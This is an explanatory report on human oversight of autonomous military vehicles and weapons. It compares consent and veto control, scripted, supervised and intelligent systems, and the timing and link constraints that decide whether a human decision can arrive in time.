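Cook and Smallman illustrate the operator's role in these procedures with the example of monitoring a vehicle's health. With no automation, the operator must watch all the gauges and spot every abnormal reading. Simple automation raises an alert for every reading outside its normal range, and the operator decides which ones matter. In an arrangement similar to management by consent, the software selects the readings that seem important, and the operator approves or dismisses each alert. In one similar to management by exception, the software determines which readings are a concern, and the operator has a limited time to dismiss its alerts. With full automation, the operator can't review the software's choice.

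Consent requires the operator to understand each proposal well enough to approve it, and to answer before the opportunity passes. Exception requires the operator to keep watching, recognise a bad action and object before the deadline. A distracted operator may therefore prevent a useful action under consent, or allow a harmful one under exception.

The safer procedure depends on the action. The coast guard might let its aircraft turn away from a thunderstorm by exception, because the aircraft could be lost while waiting for approval and an unnecessary turn would waste only a few minutes. It would probably require consent before the aircraft abandoned a search for survivors. The same aircraft can follow both rules on one flight, since designers can choose a different division of work for each activity in a mission. This is one reason the National Research Council rejects the idea that a single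 number can describe a vehicle's autonomy.

Consent also gives the operator control only over what the system proposes, and the system has to recognise that a proposal is needed. If the software classes the motionless boat as a floating log, it won't prompt anyone, however careful the operator is. The Council wanted automated systems to become better at judging whether they could achieve their goals and at asking for help when they couldn't. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, reserves his highest level of supervised autonomy for robots that consult a human expert when they judge it necessary. Such a robot needs less attention, but its supervisor depends heavily on its ability to recognise its own limits.

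A British industry code for uncrewed vessels shorter than 24 metres, which the National Academies reproduce, contains the same two procedures under other names. Under "directed" control, which corresponds to consent, the vessel acts only if the operator commands or permits it. Under "delegated" control, which corresponds to exception, the vessel reports its planned action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a certain time.

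The names mean different things in different documents. In its guidelines, Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, uses "human delegated" for a system whose decisions a human must confirm, whereas a "delegated" vessel under the British code may act unless a human objects. Cook and Smallman use "human supervised" for the arrangement that resembles consent, while Bureau Veritas uses it for a ship that acts without waiting for a human.

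### What people contribute, and what is hardest to automate

The National Research Council divides human contributions to a mission into three categories. Control and authorisation covers approving activities, issuing tasking orders, controlling the vehicle's path, monitoring its systems and passing information to the people who need it. Coordination covers managing vehicles, sensors and supplies such as fuel, setting timelines, issuing subordinate orders and reporting equipment failures. Intelligence covers interpreting sensor data, building a picture of the situation, planning activities and diagnosing faults.

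The Council recommended a stage of research for each major shortfall but did not rank the shortfalls by difficulty. It judged that automatic cues to help a human identify targets were ready for advanced development, since the algorithms existed and mainly needed to be combined with suitable sensors and a human interface. Planning for teams of vehicles needed both applied research and advanced development. Diagnosing problems that affect a whole mission was further behind and needed basic and applied research. The Council assigned three problems to basic research alone: choosing tactics against a threat in real time, learning during a mission to cope with unanticipated events, and understanding an operator's speech or gestures.

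This evidence suggests that the hard part to automate in 2005 was deciding how to respond to something unplanned. Finding the motionless boat would have been easier to automate than deciding that it justified abandoning the patrol. The order of tasks by difficulty has probably changed since then. The Council called natural communication with operators a very difficult problem to solve in general, while the Belfer Center (2025) lists large language models among the advances driving development of uncrewed wingmen.

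Authorisation is difficult to automate because its purpose is to show that a responsible person considered the action and accepted it. A program can easily approve a request in a fraction of a second, but an automatic approval does not show this. Better software can improve the information behind the decision, but it cannot supply the person's consent.

Cook and Smallman offer a more practical way to divide the remaining work. They asked 13 experts from a commercial drone company to assign tasks to people and machines about 20 years in the future. The criteria were whether a task needs long-term knowledge, how much it depends on context, how much information it involves at once, and how serious a failure would be. By these criteria, tracking fuel across several aircraft suits software because the rules are clear and there are many numbers to follow, while interpreting a strange boat's behaviour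 suits a person. However, the interviewers told the experts that a human supervisor would always be critical, so the exercise cannot show whether that is true.

Automating one task can also make it more urgent to automate another. The National Research Council points out that a vehicle that does more of its own planning also needs to interpret sensor data more automatically. Planning software may be able to produce a new route in a second, but this helps little if it has to wait several minutes for someone to identify a boat.

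### How much has changed since 2005

The National Research Council reported in 2005 that vehicles in every domain depended heavily on humans in the loop to change plans after unanticipated events. Even experimental teams of aircraft relied on central control. In two American programmes, one ground station controlled a whole team, and the aircraft shared their satellite navigation positions to keep their routes apart.

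By 2026, software could do much more of the work of turning an operator's order into the vehicle's movements. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a pilot who, while flying an F-22, directed an uncrewed jet to adjust its waypoints, fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements. In October, another pilot flying an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot sent broad tactical instructions and the aircraft's software worked out how to perform them.

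Operators on the ground can send broad orders too. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, citing the manufacturer's statement, that the operator switched on the autonomy software from a ground console during the YFQ-42A's four-hour flight in February 2026. The manufacturer's push-button take-offs and landings used separate flight software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

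These tests are good evidence that a person can now change a mission without specifying each manoeuvre, but much weaker evidence that software can handle surprises alone. A person supplied the orders in each test, and none of the accounts describes an unforeseen event that the aircraft had to resolve. The Aviationist reports that details of the MQ-20 test were not disclosed, so the pilot could have been responding to changing circumstances or reading from a test plan.

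Official and research descriptions still include a human role. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) says the aircraft should have some autonomy "with humans involved in their operation". It also raises the possibility that future versions will respond to battlefield changes faster and more effectively than human operators. The Belfer Center argues that Anduril's aircraft still need a human in the loop, despite advances over older drones such as the Reaper and Global Hawk. These short, general statements reflect what the designers intend more than how often an operator has to intervene.

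In a live-fire test the Air Force announced in July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. Air Force Materiel Command emphasised that humans retained oversight of the weapon's release. "Oversight" could mean that a person had to approve the shot (management by consent) or that a person could have stopped it (management by exception).

None of this is routine yet. The U.S. Air Force ordered the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft into production in June 2026, and *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that they should begin entering service around the end of the decade. The Air Force has chosen six suppliers to compete over the mission software, which interprets broad orders, so the same instruction could produce different manoeuvres depending on whose product is installed.

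Trevithick also quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, who expects a person to remain responsible for "lethal decisions" but warns that connecting all the sensors could overwhelm that person with data. He wants software to make the choices simple and largely intuitive. This would give the software's filtering more influence over the result, because an operator who sees two clear options relies on the software's choice of what to leave out.

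The evidence is less clear for uncrewed vessels. The National Academies' review contains definitions from regulators and industry, mostly from 2018 and 2019, which describe possible arrangements but not how often operators use them. The International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping, allows for a ship to operate at more than one degree of autonomy during a voyage. The British code also allows for different levels of control for different functions on the same vessel. A coast guard boat could therefore avoid collisions under delegated control but need permission to leave its patrol area.

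In 2005, the National Research Council expected people and software to share decisions in most autonomous vehicles for the foreseeable future, but thought uncrewed submarines might be an exception because communicating underwater is difficult.

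## How scripted and intelligent systems handle a changed mission

The operator of a supervised system can change its mission during the flight. A scripted system follows the plan it had at launch, and nobody can change its mission after that. An intelligent system can make a new plan when something unexpected happens, but people still have to tell it when they want it to do something different.

### What a script contains

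The Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that ships and submarines fire at targets on land, was a scripted system when the US Navy used it against Iraq in 1991. Before each launch, planners had to choose a target, plot a route and load reference data for navigation. Froggett (1992), a retired commander and former deputy manager of the ship-launched cruise missile programme, describes this data as maps of ground height along parts of the route and pictures of the ground near the target.

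The missile tracked its position with an inertial navigator, which adds up the missile's movements and gradually drifts. To correct the drift, it matched the height of the ground below to its maps. Closer to the target, it compared its camera view with stored pictures. If the ground had changed too much to match, the missile got no correction and could be less accurate, so planners looked for scenes that stay the same.

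These maps are examples of the "physical models" that the National Research Council includes in its definition of a scripted system. They let the missile correct errors in its own position, but they contain no information about the reason for attacking the target. The missile did not detect the target either. According to Froggett, it "flies to a point in space and blows up". If the staff of a headquarters had moved out the night before, the missile would still have hit the empty building.

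Froggett reports that the Navy launched 288 Tomahawks during the war and that about 85% hit their targets. He adds that the planners had months to prepare, working ashore from lists of potential targets, and he doubts that this approach would suit a fast-moving war. Nobody could recall a missile after launch, and it could not attack an unexpected target as a pilot might.

### Homing on a target that moves

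A homing missile can respond when its target moves, which the 1991 Tomahawk could not do. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguish preset guidance, in which people program the target and flight path before launch, from homing guidance, in which an onboard computer keeps recalculating the path.

Suppose a homing missile is chasing a truck, and the truck turns left. The missile's sensor measures the new direction and its computer works out a new course, but the goal of hitting that truck stays the same. If the commander learns that the truck is carrying prisoners, the missile will still hit it, because the truck's heat and movement haven't changed.

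Some missiles search for a type of target. Before launching the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, an operator can assign it an area and load a description of the armoured vehicles it should look for. It reportedly uses detailed radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings. The operator has to judge in advance whether any civilians or friendly forces are in the area. Michael Horowitz describes a similar weapon in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Its software is trained to recognise Russian tanks and checks successive images until it finds one. But it would also identify a Russian tank as a target if friendly troops had captured it and were driving it home.

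### Adding a data link to a cruise missile

The Block IV Tomahawk, the version with a data link, entered service in 2004. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025), operators can redirect it by satellite to any of 15 stored alternative targets or to any other satellite navigation coordinates. It can also circle while waiting and send back pictures from its camera.

Aerospace Testing International describes a test in which a destroyer launched a Block IV missile, which took a photograph, transmitted it to headquarters and began to circle. Controllers in Bahrain then gave it a new aim point on an island off California, and it dived onto the target there.

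A controller who sends the missile to a stored alternative is only choosing between scripts that planners have already written, but one who sends new coordinates can respond to something the planners did not foresee. In both cases a person decides where the missile should go and the missile works out how to get there, much as in a supervised drone. The link brings the Block IV closer to the supervised class but does not place it fully there, because the missile still has a complete mission to carry out if it receives no message.

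A link also achieves little if nobody has fresh information to send. *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet* (Druce, Grebe and Brewer, 2018) reports that the Navy spent about a decade experimenting to make full use of the Tomahawk's network features, with recent work on moving targets. A single experiment might need an aircraft to report the target's position, a command centre, a ship's crew and a simulated missile, and could take a year or longer to arrange.

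### Who chooses Harpy's targets?

Harpy, the Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radars, follows a more flexible script than a cruise missile does. It flies to an area that people set in advance and switches on a sensor that detects radar signals. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that it may have preprogrammed rules for which targets to prefer and for moving on to secondary targets if it can't find those.

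Harpy can handle changes its planners expected, such as an enemy moving a radar to another hill. It cannot detect a ceasefire on its own, so if the two sides agree to one an hour after launch and nobody can send the weapon a message, it may still attack the next matching radar that switches on.

Whether a human chooses the radar that Harpy attacks is disputed, largely because the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), has given conflicting accounts. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) quotes a June 2015 email to Saxon in which IAI claims that a person is always in the loop when the weapon acquires a target, and denies that the company's current systems have a loitering mode. But Saxon also quotes IAI promotional material that describes Harpy loitering for many hours and attacking radars autonomously. He concludes that the last human decision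 is to launch the weapon, and that nobody makes a separate judgment about the target.

The company's later descriptions support Saxon. IAI's *HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) calls Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and "fire and forget". The word "autonomous" proves little by itself, because missile makers also use it for weapons that only find a target people have already assigned. IAI also advertises on a product page that operators can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is, which is stronger evidence. If nobody knows where the radar is before launch, and the weapon needs no instructions afterwards, it is hard to see when a person could have chosen that particular radar.

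The newer models may explain part of the contradiction. The Harop and the Harpy NG, both upgrades of the original, can operate either with a human in the loop or fully autonomously, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. With a human in the loop, an operator supervises the search and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop this way in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian military targets. IAI offers the smaller Mini Harpy with the same two modes. The company's email could be accurate for these weapons in one mode, but it does not match what the company has published about the original Harpy.

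The term "loitering munition" is used for both remotely controlled and fully autonomous weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most are remotely controlled. In their 2017 data, only four models in service could find and attack targets without human help after launch, and all four were Israeli. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, however, cites Scharre's definition of loitering munitions as fully autonomous weapons that no human can stop.

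CNAS (2014) described Harpy's technology as unsophisticated and decades old, and asked why states had not built more such weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen partly explain this by noting that the United States, Britain and Germany all began similar projects but cancelled them because of technical problems, cost and controversy over letting machines choose targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times.

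### How an intelligent system makes a new plan

Unlike Harpy, which selects from options that people wrote before launch, an intelligent system can put together a new plan. The example below uses invented numbers and is adapted from *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020). An uncrewed submarine must travel from point A to point D and inspect points B and C on the way. It reaches B late because of a strong current.

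1. The software estimates the submarine's state. It has enough battery for 100 more minutes, and the current is making each leg take 30% longer than planned.
2. It looks up its goals and constraints. It should inspect C, but it must reach D, where a ship will collect it.
3. It searches for a plan. The legs from B to C and from C to D would take 90 minutes in calm water, but will now take 117. Going straight to D would take 60 minutes in calm water and will now take 78.
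4. It checks the best plan against the constraints. The direct route leaves 22 minutes of battery and hits no known obstacle.
5. It carries out the plan by sending the new course to the autopilot.
6. It monitors the results. If the current weakens after ten minutes, it can search again and may find that it has time for C after all.

In a less autonomous submarine, an operator would rearrange the tasks. Atyabi and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous submarine that can plan a path between two points and avoid collisions but relies on a person to decide which tasks to skip.

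Searching for a plan is difficult because the number of possible plans grows very quickly. A vehicle can visit 10 places in about 3.6 million orders, and 15 places in about 1.3 trillion. A computer that checks a million orders per second would need less than four seconds for 10 places, but about 15 days for 15. Practical planners therefore use shortcuts that rule out most possible plans, and may accept one that is good enough but not necessarily the best.

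Engineers also design vehicles to keep operating safely while they search for a new plan. *Autonomous Systems* (Watson and Scheidt, 2005), a survey by two engineers at Johns Hopkins University, describes a common design with three layers that run at the same time. The fastest layer reacts within seconds, for example by steering away from an obstacle. The middle layer works over minutes, following the current plan or switching to a backup prepared in advance. The slowest layer works over hours and decides whether the whole mission needs a new plan.

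Some planning software uses Markov decision processes, a mathematical method for handling uncertain outcomes. In simplified form, the software multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose the submarine must map a harbour and can take a short route, with a 20% chance of being lost, or a long one, with a 1% chance. People have assigned 10 points to an early map, 6 to a late map, and minus 100 to the loss of the submarine.

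- Short route: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −100) = −12
- Long route: (0.99 × 6) + (0.01 × −100) = 4.94

The software chooses the long route. But if the commander needs the map for a rescue that night, an early map might be worth 200 points and a late one nothing. The short route would then score 140 and the long route −1, even though the sea and the submarine haven't changed. The software can calculate the best route in either case, but a person has to enter the new point values.

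### Remote Agent and its successors

In 1999, NASA tested onboard planning in space by running its Remote Agent software on the experimental probe Deep Space One. The National Research Council explains that Remote Agent drew up timelines of activities, arranged small steps to achieve larger goals and carried out the resulting plans. The software also used probabilistic models of the probe's hardware to diagnose failures and plan around them.

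Software can diagnose a fault by comparing how likely each possible cause is. If a spacecraft signals a valve to open and the pressure doesn't rise, either the valve is stuck or the pressure sensor has failed. If valves stick once in 1,000 uses and sensors fail once in 10,000, a stuck valve is about ten times as likely. The software can then look for a plan that doesn't need that valve.

The Council considered Remote Agent a significant demonstration. But the software's planning concerned the probe's own activities and equipment, so it is weaker evidence of how such software would perform on a battlefield, where an enemy may be trying to deceive it.

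The demonstration did not quickly lead to routine use of such software. Watson and Scheidt wrote in 2005 that much research on autonomous spacecraft had failed to reach real missions because of problems with verification (showing that a system meets its requirements). Space engineers generally kept designs simple and gave the spacecraft a branching script, with a prepared response to each event they had anticipated.

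Military replanning was also mostly experimental then, and the Office of Naval Research was funding programmes on it. Uncrewed submarines were ahead of other vehicles, but fifteen years later Atyabi and colleagues still described them as limited to very specific tasks, with little real autonomy.

In recent flights of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a person gave the orders and the software only determined how to carry them out. The flights therefore demonstrated a narrower capability than mission-level replanning.

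Some weapons already in service can do parts of what an intelligent system does. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Brimstone missiles fired together can coordinate so that they don't all hit the same vehicle. This is a form of collaboration, one of the four tasks the Council assigns to an intelligent system's software. But dividing vehicles among missiles is much easier than deciding whether the attack still makes sense.

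### One changed mission in all three classes

In a hypothetical mission, an unarmed, uncrewed aircraft is searching a valley for enemy rocket launchers at 120 kilometres per hour, or 2 kilometres per minute. The commander learns that a friendly patrol is missing at the far end of the valley and wants the aircraft to look for it first. At the same time, the aircraft's camera picks up the tents of a field hospital 10 kilometres ahead.

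The laws of war protect hospitals, and in this example the aircraft has orders to stay at least 2 kilometres away from them. The hospital is not on the aircraft's map, and both the current route and the direct route to the patrol pass over the tents. The aircraft will enter the forbidden zone in four minutes unless it turns. The commander's decision calls for retasking because it changes the mission requirements, while the hospital calls only for replanning because the order to avoid hospitals already exists.

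The times below are assumptions for the sake of illustration.

| Class | New priority, with a link | Hospital, with a link | Both events, without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 1 minute to select a stored route, if one happens to suit | 1 minute after somebody reports the hospital, if a stored route avoids it | The aircraft continues the old search and enters the zone after 4 minutes |
| Supervised | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds | The aircraft continues the old search or follows a preset response, such as flying home, and nobody identifies the hospital |
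| Intelligent | 1 minute 20 seconds | 25 seconds | The aircraft avoids the hospital but continues the old search |

A purely scripted aircraft has no link, so only the last column applies to it. The other two columns show what an operator could do if engineers added a simple link, as they did with the Tomahawk. The operator could choose among stored routes, but planners who did not know about the hospital may not have stored one that avoids it.

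For the supervised aircraft, the software takes 10 seconds to flag the tents and the operator takes 90 seconds to identify them. Marking the forbidden zone takes 20 seconds, finding a new route takes 10, approving it takes 20 and loading it takes 10. The new priority takes longer because the commander takes a minute to explain it, the operator takes a minute to enter the new search area and another to check the result, and the software takes 20 seconds to plan and load the route.

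If one operator handles both events in turn, dealing with the hospital first gets the aircraft onto a safe route with 80 seconds to spare, and it receives its new task after six minutes. Dealing with the patrol first sends the aircraft straight towards the hospital, and it enters the zone two minutes before the second change is ready.

The intelligent aircraft needs 5 seconds to identify the hospital, 10 to find a new route, 5 to check it and 5 to start turning. It can do all this without a link. It needs 20 seconds to plan for the missing patrol, but the commander still needs a minute to send the order. If the link is down, the aircraft will keep searching for rocket launchers instead of the patrol.

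The intelligent aircraft's speed is also useful only if it has identified the tents correctly. If dust covers the red crosses on the roofs, the software might classify the hospital as a market. A human operator could make the same mistake, but could also remember that an aid agency announced a new hospital the day before, or phone someone to ask. The aircraft can use such information only if somebody has supplied it or given the aircraft a way to get it.

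### Speed, predictability and testing

The National Research Council argues that a vehicle with low endurance that replans quickly can be as effective as one with high endurance that replans slowly. Suppose an aircraft can fly for 10 hours but meets 12 surprises, and circles for 20 minutes each time while people on the ground make a new plan. It loses 4 hours and has 6 left for its mission. If onboard software can replan in one minute, an aircraft that can fly for only 6 hours and 12 minutes will get just as much done. The Council cautioned that the technology for fast planning was not yet in place in 2005.

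The Council also says that this speed requires a more complex vehicle. More autonomy reduces dependence on communications and staff, but the vehicle needs better sensors, more computing power and more monitoring of its own condition.

Scripted systems are the easiest to test because testers know the planned route and targets before launch and can simulate the flight many times with different winds and navigation errors. But testing a scripted missile can't show that its target will still be the right one when it arrives. That depends on the intelligence and planning, and nobody can correct either after launch.

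Tests of a supervised system have to include the operator and the communications link. People vary more than software does, and the same person may respond differently when tired. But an operator can also notice a problem that no tester thought of, which is a good reason to accept some of this variation.

Intelligent systems are the hardest to test because their behaviour depends on combinations of events. If a planner's choice depends on only 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and simulating each one for ten seconds would take about 121 days. A real vehicle must handle distances, weather and camera images, which vary far more than yes-or-no conditions, so testers can try only a tiny sample of the possible combinations.

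The software can also do exactly what its programmers wrote and still behave badly. Saxon points out that software fails because of errors in its code or design, including poor interaction between systems, rather than by breaking like a mechanical part. The Council was concerned about "emergent behaviors", which appear unexpectedly during a mission because of the system's own decision-making. For example, a planner with orders to keep a road in view and stay away from enemy guns could satisfy both by having an aircraft circle for hours above a village, even though the noise terrifies the people there.

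Designers can reduce the risk by having a separate, simple program check each plan before the vehicle carries it out. Finding the best route among 15 places may take days, but checking that the aircraft has enough fuel for a given route only requires adding up the fuel for each leg and comparing the total with what is in the tank. Testers can examine such a checker much more thoroughly than the planner. However, it can only enforce limits that somebody thought to write down, so it would approve the flight over the village unless it had a rule against it.

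Militaries also need to know when their test results stop applying. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) compiled 565 questions about the risks of intelligent systems in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy. They want tests to represent the operating environment as fully as practicable, and they want commanders to be able to adjust a system's degree of autonomy as conditions change. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the US military should require certification before awarding contracts, so that the military and Congress know the conditions in which a system is most likely to fail.

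Stumborg and colleagues also warn that a long or wide-ranging mission can invalidate the risk assessment made before it began. This applies to simple weapons as much as to intelligent ones. The Harpy NG can loiter for nine hours, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, so a commander who finds no civilians near a radar site in the morning can't assume there will be none in the afternoon. In a 2023 post for the ICRC, Bode and Watts raise a similar concern about loitering munitions aimed at people, some of which can fly for six hours. A more predictable algorithm would not remove this problem, because people and vehicles would still move around the area after launch.

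## When the human decision cannot arrive in time

An operator can correct a supervised system only if the correction arrives before the harm happens. A missile attack on a ship may be over too quickly for that. In other cases the operator would have time, but the communications link is slow or an enemy has jammed it.

### The time condition

A human can stay in the loop only if this condition holds:

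detection + transmission + queueing + human decision + return transmission + execution ≤ time available

Queueing is the time a report waits while the operator deals with something else. Execution is the time the machine takes to carry out the order.

Suppose a ship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 15 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, slightly slower than sound, the missile will hit in 50 seconds. At 850 metres per second it will hit in about 18. The times in the table are invented for illustration.

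| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The radar detects and tracks the missile | 4 |
| The warning reaches the operator's screen | 1 |
| The warning waits while the operator finishes another task | 5 |
| The operator decides | 12 |
| The order reaches the weapon | 1 |
| The weapon fires and its interceptor reaches the missile | 10 |
| Total | 33 |

The crew has 17 seconds to spare against the slower missile. The interceptor would arrive about 15 seconds after the faster missile hits the ship. The radar, the weapon and the two messages together take 16 seconds, which leaves the operator less than 2 seconds to notice the warning, understand it and approve the shot against the faster missile.

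Several slow missiles can cause the same problem as one fast one. If four missiles arrive together at 300 metres per second and the operator starts considering the first immediately, the interceptors reach them after 28, 40, 52 and 64 seconds. The last two interceptors are too late because the operator considers the missiles one at a time.

Designers can deal with this by replacing consent with a veto, so that the weapon fires unless somebody objects. In the example, the weapon has to fire within 7.6 seconds of detection to stop the faster missile. The operator sees the warning at 5 seconds and an objection takes 1 second to arrive, which leaves 1.6 seconds to object. The operator would have the same 1.6 seconds to approve under consent, so a veto gives no extra time. If the operator doesn't respond in time, the weapon fires at something nobody has judged, whereas under consent it would not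 fire and the missile would hit the ship.

### Phalanx, Aegis and tank defences

Real systems are about as fast as the invented one. The Rapier, Britain's main air defence system in 2017, took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. A missile flying at 850 metres per second covers about 5 kilometres in that time.

The Phalanx gun's computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path would hit the ship and how fast it is moving. It fires only at objects whose speed falls within limits the crew can adjust. Guns of this type rarely carry equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, so air-defence crews generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft beforehand to mark out where it is safe to fire. Much of the human judgement about a Phalanx engagement happens before there is a target.

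Air defences commonly offer both a consent mode and a veto mode, and the sources differ on which is normal for guns like Phalanx. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, writes that an operator usually identifies threats and fires the gun, and turns on automatic mode only when there are too many threats to handle. An override switch can then stop the gun. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns usually run in automatic mode because the guns are the last line of defence, but warn that information on the rules crews follow is scarce.

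Aegis, the combat system of many American warships, handles both attack and defence. Its crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles. They can restrict it this way because other threats give a person more time to judge them. An aircraft 200 kilometres away that approaches at 250 metres per second, for example, will take more than 13 minutes to arrive.

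The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) contrasts the Patriot missile system, which needs a human to press "Confirm", with Phalanx, which has an "Abort" button. The contrast is useful but oversimplified, since Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Patriot's mode depends on the threat. The article is more convincing on why a veto can fail. The gun keeps firing if the person at the abort button is distracted, dead or flooded with data.

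Active protection systems on tanks have even less time, because they shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit the vehicle. A system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away, a distance the missile covers in 1.3 seconds at 300 metres per second. All 17 models that Boulanin and Verbruggen identified detect, select and engage targets by themselves. The crew can shut the system down, but their most useful decision is whether to switch it on while friendly soldiers are walking beside the tank.

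In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz estimated that at least 30 countries had supervised automatic defences. Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. The later count covers a broader category and includes systems as old as the Soviet S-75, introduced in 1957, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth. The later count is now nine years old, and neither count shows how often crews use the automatic mode.

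### Sentry guns have more time

Robotic sentry guns watch a border or a base and can shoot at people. The South Korean Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person 3 kilometres away in daylight. A person walking at 5 kilometres per hour would take 36 minutes to cover that distance. An intruder with a rifle could open fire sooner, but an operator would usually still have minutes to check the image, call out a warning and consult a commander.

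The manufacturer, DODAAM, nevertheless designed the gun to do everything by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which the operator enters a password and gives the order to shoot. The gun can also run unsupervised or with a supervisor who can override it. DODAAM claims that all its customers chose the password mode. Two other models, Israel's Sentry Tech and South Korea's now retired SGR-A1, reportedly alert an operator who then takes control, although sources conflict on the SGR-A1.

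Keeping a human in the loop has large benefits here and few drawbacks. These guns detect people mainly by heat and movement, and can't distinguish civilians from soldiers.

### Cyber defence

Attacks on computer networks can leave far less time to respond than missile attacks do. Suppose an infected laptop tries to break into 50 other computers every second. It will make 15,000 attempts if an analyst takes five minutes to read the alert and disconnect it, but only five if software disconnects it in a tenth of a second.

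Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, warned in a 2013 report that Scharre and Horowitz reproduce that a supervisor's power to override armed robots may be limited. He reasoned that robots often make decisions in nanoseconds and that the supervisor may not have access to the information behind those decisions. Both points apply at least as well to software that defends a network.

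But people can undo many cyber defences. If the laptop turns out to be clean, the analyst can reconnect it, and its owner has lost an hour of work. A late veto is therefore much less serious when the action is easy to reverse than when a missile has already hit an aircraft. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records or a warship's navigation computer may not be easy to reverse, so an administrator could let the software disconnect laptops by itself but require consent for a short list of critical machines.

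### Delay, bandwidth, jamming and water

A slow communications link can also make a human decision late. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports delays of two to three seconds between pilots and first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that send a camera picture to the pilot's goggles. A truck at 60 kilometres per hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering at a place the truck has already left.

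Limited bandwidth affects an operator's judgement more than their control, because pictures contain far more data than orders. A one-megabyte photograph takes 40 seconds to send at 200 kilobits per second. An operator on a poor link may therefore be able to order a strike but not see what the weapon will hit.

Crowded frequencies can delay a drone before it takes off. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes as many as a dozen drone teams competing for a handful of frequencies, with waits of up to half an hour. A hill or a tall building can also block the signal, and drones often lose it as they descend towards a target.

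Jamming drowns out the signal with stronger radio noise. According to CSIS, Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers also bring down its own drones.

Under water, physics limits communication more than the enemy does. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so submerged vehicles mostly communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. If an uncrewed submarine is 15 kilometres from its ship, a question and its answer take about 20 seconds to travel, plus any time spent thinking. Sound also carries little data. At 5,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte photograph would take almost 27 minutes to send.

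### What the vehicle does when the link fails

Designers have to choose in advance what a vehicle will do when it loses contact with its operator. That choice affects the vehicle's class of autonomy while the link is down. The classes in the table follow from the definitions used by the National Research Council and by Scharre and Horowitz.

| Response | What happens | Class while the link is down |
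|---|---|---|
| Return | The vehicle goes home by a stored route | Scripted |
| Loiter | It circles or waits at a set place | Scripted, then supervised again if the link returns before the fuel runs out |
| Continue | It carries on with its mission | Scripted if the plan is fixed, closer to intelligent if software can make a new one |
| Abort | It breaks off its attack or shuts down its weapon | Scripted, with no further use of force |
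| Finish the attack | It steers into the target the operator marked | Close to scripted; the human was in the loop for choosing the target but can no longer stop the attack |

If a drone goes on to look for a target that nobody has marked, the human is also out of the loop in choosing the target.

None of these responses is safe in every situation. An aircraft that flies straight home may pass through a storm or lead the enemy to its base. One that loiters above an air defence site is likely to be shot down. Published details of Trophy, an Israeli active protection system, suggest that it shuts down if it is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle and the link to the operator fails. This prevents it from firing without supervision but leaves the vehicle unprotected.

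An enemy who knows how drones respond to a lost signal can also exploit that response. If the drones go home, jamming is enough to defeat the attack. If they finish the attack, jamming won't save the target, and it will stop the operator from calling off a mistaken strike.

### How Ukrainian drones finish an attack

Ukraine has made the last response in the table common. One example is the VGI-9, a guidance system that CSIS describes as one of the most widely used. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, flies the drone towards the target area and watches an on-screen measure of interference. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot has found a target and confirmed it by eye, a lock-on function flies the drone. The pilot can still make small corrections if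 the link works, and the drone continues alone if it doesn't.

Locking on early defeats the small jammers. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes 36 seconds to reach a vehicle that its pilot marks from 1 kilometre away. If a jammer covers the last 300 metres, nobody can intervene for the final 11 seconds. A civilian car could pull up beside the target in that time, though the drone would have far too little time to search for another target.

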